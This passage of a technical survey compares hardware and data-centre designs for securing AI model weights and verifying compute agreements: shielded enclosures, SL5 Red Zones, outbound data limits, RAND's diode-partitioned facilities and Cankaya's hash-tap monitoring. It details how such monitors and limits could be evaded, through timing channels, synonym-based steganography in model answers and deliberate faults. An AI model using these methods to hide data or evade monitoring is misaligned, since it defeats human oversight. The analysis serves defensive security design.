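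The total energy used also puts an upper bound on how much computation the owner could have done. At full speed, an H100 performs about 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, so 10²⁶ operations would take at least 10 gigawatt-hours. This bound is approximate because a chip does somewhat more work per joule at a lower voltage, and it differs by chip type.

Software can change the pattern of power use over time through gap filling and power burners. For example, an owner could fill the pauses in a training run to make it look like something else. Petrie and Aarne's claim that power data is difficult to falsify without physical changes therefore seems too optimistic about the pattern. It is much harder to do a lot of computation while appearing to use little energy, so total energy use is better evidence than the pattern for an agreement that limits computation. The total also reveals less about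 the owner's work.

### Cooling through a shield

Almost all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat, which must leave through the same enclosure that keeps signals and tools apart. Petrie and Aarne describe two arrangements. The enclosure wall can run between the chip and its cooler, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the cooler can sit inside the enclosure, with air or liquid passing through the wall.

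A plain metal wall between the chip and its cooler would be easy to add. By calculation, 1,200 watts passing through 50 square centimetres of copper 3 millimetres thick raises the chip's temperature by about 2°C, not counting the joints. A tamper sensor is harder to add because, if its conductive mesh sits on a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, the film alone adds about 120°C. The mesh would need a material that insulates electrically but still conducts heat, such as a suitable ceramic.

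Air cooling needs large openings. To remove 1,200 watts while warming by 15°C, air must flow at about 66 litres a second. This means a speed of 6.6 metres a second through a vent 10 centimetres square. An open vent that size would let through radio waves above about 1.5 GHz, so the designer would fill it with narrow metal tubes, like the ones that carry optical fibre through a shielded wall.

The half-inch tubes in the Department of Defense handbook block frequencies up to about 12 GHz, but the newest data-centre links produce strong signals up to about 50 GHz because they send 200 gigabits a second on each lane using four signal levels. Tubes 2 millimetres wide block everything below 75 GHz. If they are 10 millimetres long, each one weakens low frequencies by 136 dB, but the vent needs about 2,500 of them. In the worst case, their leaks add up and reduce the protection by 68 dB, to 68 dB.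 Making the tubes 5 millimetres longer would restore the lost 68 dB but make it harder to push air through them.

An intruder could also push a thin probe through a straight tube. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no direct line of sight, and using radio waves inside the enclosure to detect any change in its shape. They add that tests of the radio method they cite had used only metal probes, so it might miss a glass or plastic tool.

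Liquid cooling needs a much smaller opening. Water flowing at 1.7 litres a minute and warming by 10°C can carry away 1,200 watts, and that flow fits through a tube less than 5 millimetres wide. The designer should bond a metal tube to the shield where it enters, like any other conductor. Water also lowers the frequency above which radio waves can pass through the tube by a factor of eight or nine, although it absorbs many of the waves that enter. In Petrie and Aarne's other option, which needs no opening, the liquid inside stays in a closed loop and transfers its heat through a solid wall to a separate loop outside.

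Even then, the temperature of the outside water follows the load. At 1.7 litres a minute, a 500-watt change in load alters the water's temperature by about 4°C. A battery doesn't help, because it smooths the electricity entering the enclosure but not the heat leaving it. Converting the difference between the load and a fixed power level into heat inside the enclosure keeps both constant. Adding water to the inner loop is a cheaper partial measure, since each extra litre can absorb the 5,000 joules from half a training cycle while warming by only 1.2°C. A slow enough signal would still get through, as it would with a battery.

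## Data-centre designs: red zones, data diodes and low-trust monitors

An enclosure around a single accelerator leaves little space for energy stores, filters and cooling vents. A room has much more, and guards can watch its doors. Three designs from 2026 put the boundary around a room or a cluster of accelerators instead. Two protect the owner's secrets, while the third lets an inspector check what the owner does with the chips.

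### Red Zones and Black Zones

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an AI company could protect its most valuable models from a foreign intelligence service. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. A company at this level could plausibly stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force behind it wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

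A *Red Zone* is an area where people or machines may handle protected information. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, radio-shielded barrier, and every machine inside uses cables instead of wireless links. Dedicated power conditioning is meant to stop outsiders from inferring the machines' activity from the power line. A *Black Zone* can be in the same building, but it has no network path to protected information.

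This meaning of black is stricter than the encryptor's, because an encryptor's black side receives encrypted data from the red side, while a Black Zone has no connection to a Red Zone, even an encrypted one. The line connecting Red Zones at different sites is the closest match to the encryptor's black side.

Each end of that line has at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The inner one encrypts the data, and the outer one encrypts the result. If the outer encryptor has a hidden weakness, an attacker who exploits it still gets only ciphertext. If the inner one fails and sends plaintext, the outer one encrypts it. If each supplier's encryptor has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000, provided the two boxes use separate keys.

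A hostile inner encryptor is harder to contain because it handles the plaintext. It could signal by varying the gaps between packets, and the outer encryptor would pass those gaps on unless it retimed the traffic. Two encryptors in series also fail more often than one. If each works 99.9% of the time, the pair works about 99.8% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups for encryptors that block traffic when they fail.

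Thiergart and colleagues also leave open which standard the encryptors should meet. Their draft requires certification to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which commercial products can obtain. NSA certifies *Type 1* encryptors to a higher standard, but only governments and their contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues say Type 1 equipment may be preferable where the government cooperates. They aren't sure that any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance link against an attacker this capable.

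The accelerators that hold a model's weights go in a *Weight Enclave*, a separate part of the network inside a Red Zone. They run only code that the company has tested and signed, and they sit in shielded racks built to an NSA specification. The draft doesn't specify whether the racks must meet the full specification or a reduced one. Under the far-field rule, an interceptor could read a rack with 40 dB less shielding from 100 times as far away, unless the room's own shielding made up the difference. How much shielding a rack needs therefore depends on the room, and the draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

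For emissions, the draft relies on NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, a set of laboratory tests for equipment, and doesn't cite the NSTISSC guidance on spacing. It includes power conditioning but sets no limit on how much of a change in load may reach the outside supply. Another open question is how to isolate power and cooling that several Red Zones share. Batteries and cooling water let slow signals through, so a shared power supply or water loop could carry these signals between zones.

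### A limit on outbound data

Thiergart and colleagues also propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit applies no matter who sends the data or how well they hide it. At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take 11.6 days to leave. At the TACLANE-FLEX's full speed of 1 gigabit a second, it would take 2.2 hours.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave at 1 MB/s |
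| --- | --- | --- |
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 32 microseconds |
| Page describing a training method | 3 kilobytes | 3 milliseconds |
| Model compressed to a quarter of its size | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days |
| Full model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |

The third row matters because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces quality somewhat but cuts the transfer time by three-quarters. Several enclaves holding the same model would also give a thief several outlets, each with its own limit.

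The draft gives no figure for the limit, which has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. For the full terabyte to take a year, a company would have to hold the rate to about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 8,000 *tokens* a second at about four characters of English text per token. This might be enough for a company's own researchers but not for a large public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

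Monitoring can slow theft further. If a thief has to hide the weights in 1% of the permitted traffic to avoid notice, stealing the terabyte takes about three years under a limit of 1 megabyte a second. The short secrets in the table would still get out almost at once. According to the draft, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Each enclave must occupy a single facility, no network may connect enclaves directly, and anything too big for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier delivering a terabyte a day averages 11.6 megabytes a second, but accelerators that exchange results every few seconds can't wait for the next delivery. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible or need very different methods.

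### Partitions and one-way links in RAND's design

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, intended to meet the same security level. Designers would divide each facility into partitions, connect them with data diodes, and use formally verified protocols for exchanges between them. They would also leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

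Running a model suits one-way links better than training does. A finished model has to enter the facility once, and no legitimate task requires its weights to leave. The following is a simplified example of how a request might pass through partitions and diodes, not RAND's own layout:

1. An emergency planner types a question. It crosses a diode into an intake partition, which checks its length and format.
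2. The question crosses another diode into the partition that holds the weights, where the model writes an answer.
3. The answer crosses a diode into a release partition, which has never held the weights.
4. The release partition checks that the answer is plain text below a fixed length and sends it through an outgoing diode to the planner.

Data moves in only one direction around a loop, so someone who takes over the intake partition can't read anything back from the model's partition. The sender can't receive an acknowledgement through a diode, so it has to add error-correcting data or send each message more than once.

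The diodes don't control what the answer contains. Suppose hostile code near the model could hide one bit in each word by choosing between synonyms. At 1,000 answers a day of 500 words each, sending a terabyte would take about 44,000 years, but a 256-bit key would fit in a single answer. The release partition has the same weakness as Rushby's censor.

A proof could show that nothing leaves except one reply to each accepted request. It would apply only to the software the engineers had modelled, which is a good reason to keep that software fixed. RAND lists fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access among the constraints of its design. It therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) concludes that the alternative, adding controls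 to a general-purpose system, has limited upside.

### Monitoring without a shared chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI, addresses a different problem, in which two rival states have agreed on rules for AI. Each suspects that the other is cheating and that the other's inspectors want to steal its models. Cankaya published the design as a working draft so that specialists could find its mistakes.

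The system depends on *hashes*. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same number. An inspector who holds the hash of a message can't read the message but can later check whether the operator has produced the right one. A single request to a monitored model goes through these steps:

1. The request enters a group of accelerators over its network link, and the answer leaves the same way. The inspector's *network tap* observes everything on the link.
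2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of packets, without interpreting their contents, and sends out the signed hashes.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this output. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of what each group of hashes represents.
5. Some time later, the inspector chooses hashes at random and sends the selection through a data diode into an auditing room inside the data centre.
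6. The operator supplies the matching traffic. Separate computers trusted by the operator, the inspector and a third party check it against the hashes, rerun the model and decide whether the work broke any rules.
7. If the computers agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The operator's check in step 3 is essential. If the link carries 50 gigabytes a second and the tap sends one 32-byte hash for every megabyte, the tap sends 1.6 megabytes of hashes a second. A tap that could choose those bytes freely could leak a terabyte in about a week. The check prevents this because the traffic determines every bit of a correct hash. Each signature must likewise have only one valid value, because a tap that could choose among several could hide data in its choice.

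The tap could still signal through timing or small changes in the light, so the operator passes its output through a gateway. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and releases the hashes in batches or at random times. This does the same job as an encryptor's optical isolator and retiming circuit, with the roles of light and electricity reversed. The inspector doesn't trust the operator's gateway, so another splitter sends a copy of the gateway's output back to the tap for comparison.

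Deliberate faults are harder to eliminate. Cankaya estimates that a device can leak one bit each time it produces a wrong answer on purpose, and proposes an agreed limit on such faults. That estimate looks too low if the inspector can see which answer was wrong. Corrupting one hash chosen from a million conveys about 20 bits, so 13 faults could convey a 256-bit key. The limit would have to be very strict, or the operator would have to hide which hash had failed.

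The accelerators' traffic needs cleaning too, because an operator could hide results in packet timing or headers, which later checks of hashed data wouldn't catch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a Secure Gateway Device to remove such signals. To keep the taps affordable, Cankaya would put them on the slower link that carries requests and answers, and leave the fast links between accelerators inside a guarded perimeter. A perimeter could contain a few hundred accelerators for a service that answers requests, but for training it might have to contain the whole cluster, or the inspector would need taps on the much faster internal links.

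If an operator wants to keep its cheating hidden, the inspector needs to check only a small sample of the records. For example, if the inspector checks one request in 1,000 at random and the operator runs 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Detection also requires that the forbidden requests pass a tap and that the auditing software recognises them. A random hardware error can look like cheating, so the two states would need to agree how to investigate a mismatch before accusing each other.

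### What each design protects

The table compares whose interests each design serves and what it would do to an owner who wanted to break a rule.

| Design | What it protects | From whom | Effect on the owner's use of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL5 standard | Models, research, inputs and outputs | Foreign states and insiders | None that the owner can't change |
| RAND's facility | Models, algorithms and users' data | Foreign states | Fixed software limits what it can run, but the owner chooses the software |
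| Cankaya's system | The inspector's evidence and the owner's secrets | A cheating owner and a spying inspector | Violations are likely to be discovered, but not blocked |

The first two designs draw the red/black line but provide no independent check on the owner. In the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief certifies the Red Zone. A company that wanted to train a forbidden model could do so there, and the shielding would make this harder for outsiders to notice. Cankaya's system adds a version of the trust line, but around a group of accelerators instead of around each one.

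All three are still designs. RAND says its facilities could be built today with proven technologies, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin. The SL5 draft requires accelerator protections that current products only partly provide. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says its HGX B200 and B300 systems can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation still depends on the host's main processor, and that its threat model excludes physical attacks.

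Network taps are already in commercial use. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, but those taps didn't have to resist a hostile state. The best existing traffic cleaner uses a reprogrammable switch, and nobody has yet built one in fixed circuits. Engineers still have to show that a passive splitter leaves enough light for the fastest data-centre links to work reliably.

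Companies could adopt weaker protections sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, designed to be introduced in 6 to 12 months. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, examines security gaps in AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the NIST guidance would be voluntary for private companies, though similar documents have later become contract requirements.

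### Should rival states rely on the same chip?

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors or accelerators that two rival states can both trust. In his design, each state trusts only chips made and assembled in its own country, and the two sides share simple optical parts that both can inspect. One such part, a basic splitter, is two or more glass fibres fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no hidden circuits.

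Cankaya's case rests partly on how well an attacker can hide a change to a chip. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the *dopants*, the impurities that set the silicon's electrical properties. This adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. He also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. By his account, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

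The flexHEG reports came out before Cankaya's paper, but Petrie and Aarne had already considered the same danger. They suggested an open design, random scans and processors from different manufacturers as safeguards. They also suggested FPGAs, because a saboteur at the factory might not know in advance what function the chips would perform.

Scanning is the weakest part of that answer because a change in dopants wouldn't show up as a difference from the published layout. Comparing processors is more promising because it can catch a wrong result whatever its cause, but it protects integrity much better than confidentiality. In the earlier example of three processors, majority voting cut the risk of a false result from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three can read the owner's data, the chance that at least one could leak it is 27%. A flexHEG would therefore also need something like Cankaya's output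 checks to stop a compromised processor from sending out what it had read.

Cankaya's argument has limits too. The nuclear record shows that nobody has found a way to prove a complex chip free of sabotage, but it doesn't show that rival states could never accept a small chip with several safeguards. His own system also depends on complex hardware, because rerunning a model takes powerful accelerators, which he doesn't trust either. His solution is for a small trusted computer to give the accelerators the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so they can't simply copy it. The trusted computer then only has to compare the results.

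His rule about domestic chips also favours countries with their own chip factories. The United States and China could each supply a trusted computer, but most other countries would have to rely on someone else's. The system needs guards and sensors at every monitored site, and it only works if the locations of all the sites are known. A flexHEG would need less supervision on site, but only if its enclosure could withstand years of tampering by its owner.

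For detecting secret violations in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case. His system could be added to existing data centres, and neither state would have to trust the other's claims about a chip. But it works only while the owner wants to appear compliant. If a state left the agreement and expelled the inspectors, the hashes would stop but the accelerators would keep running. A flexHEG with a tamper-responsive enclosure might still stop them, but both states would first have to trust the chip that did so.
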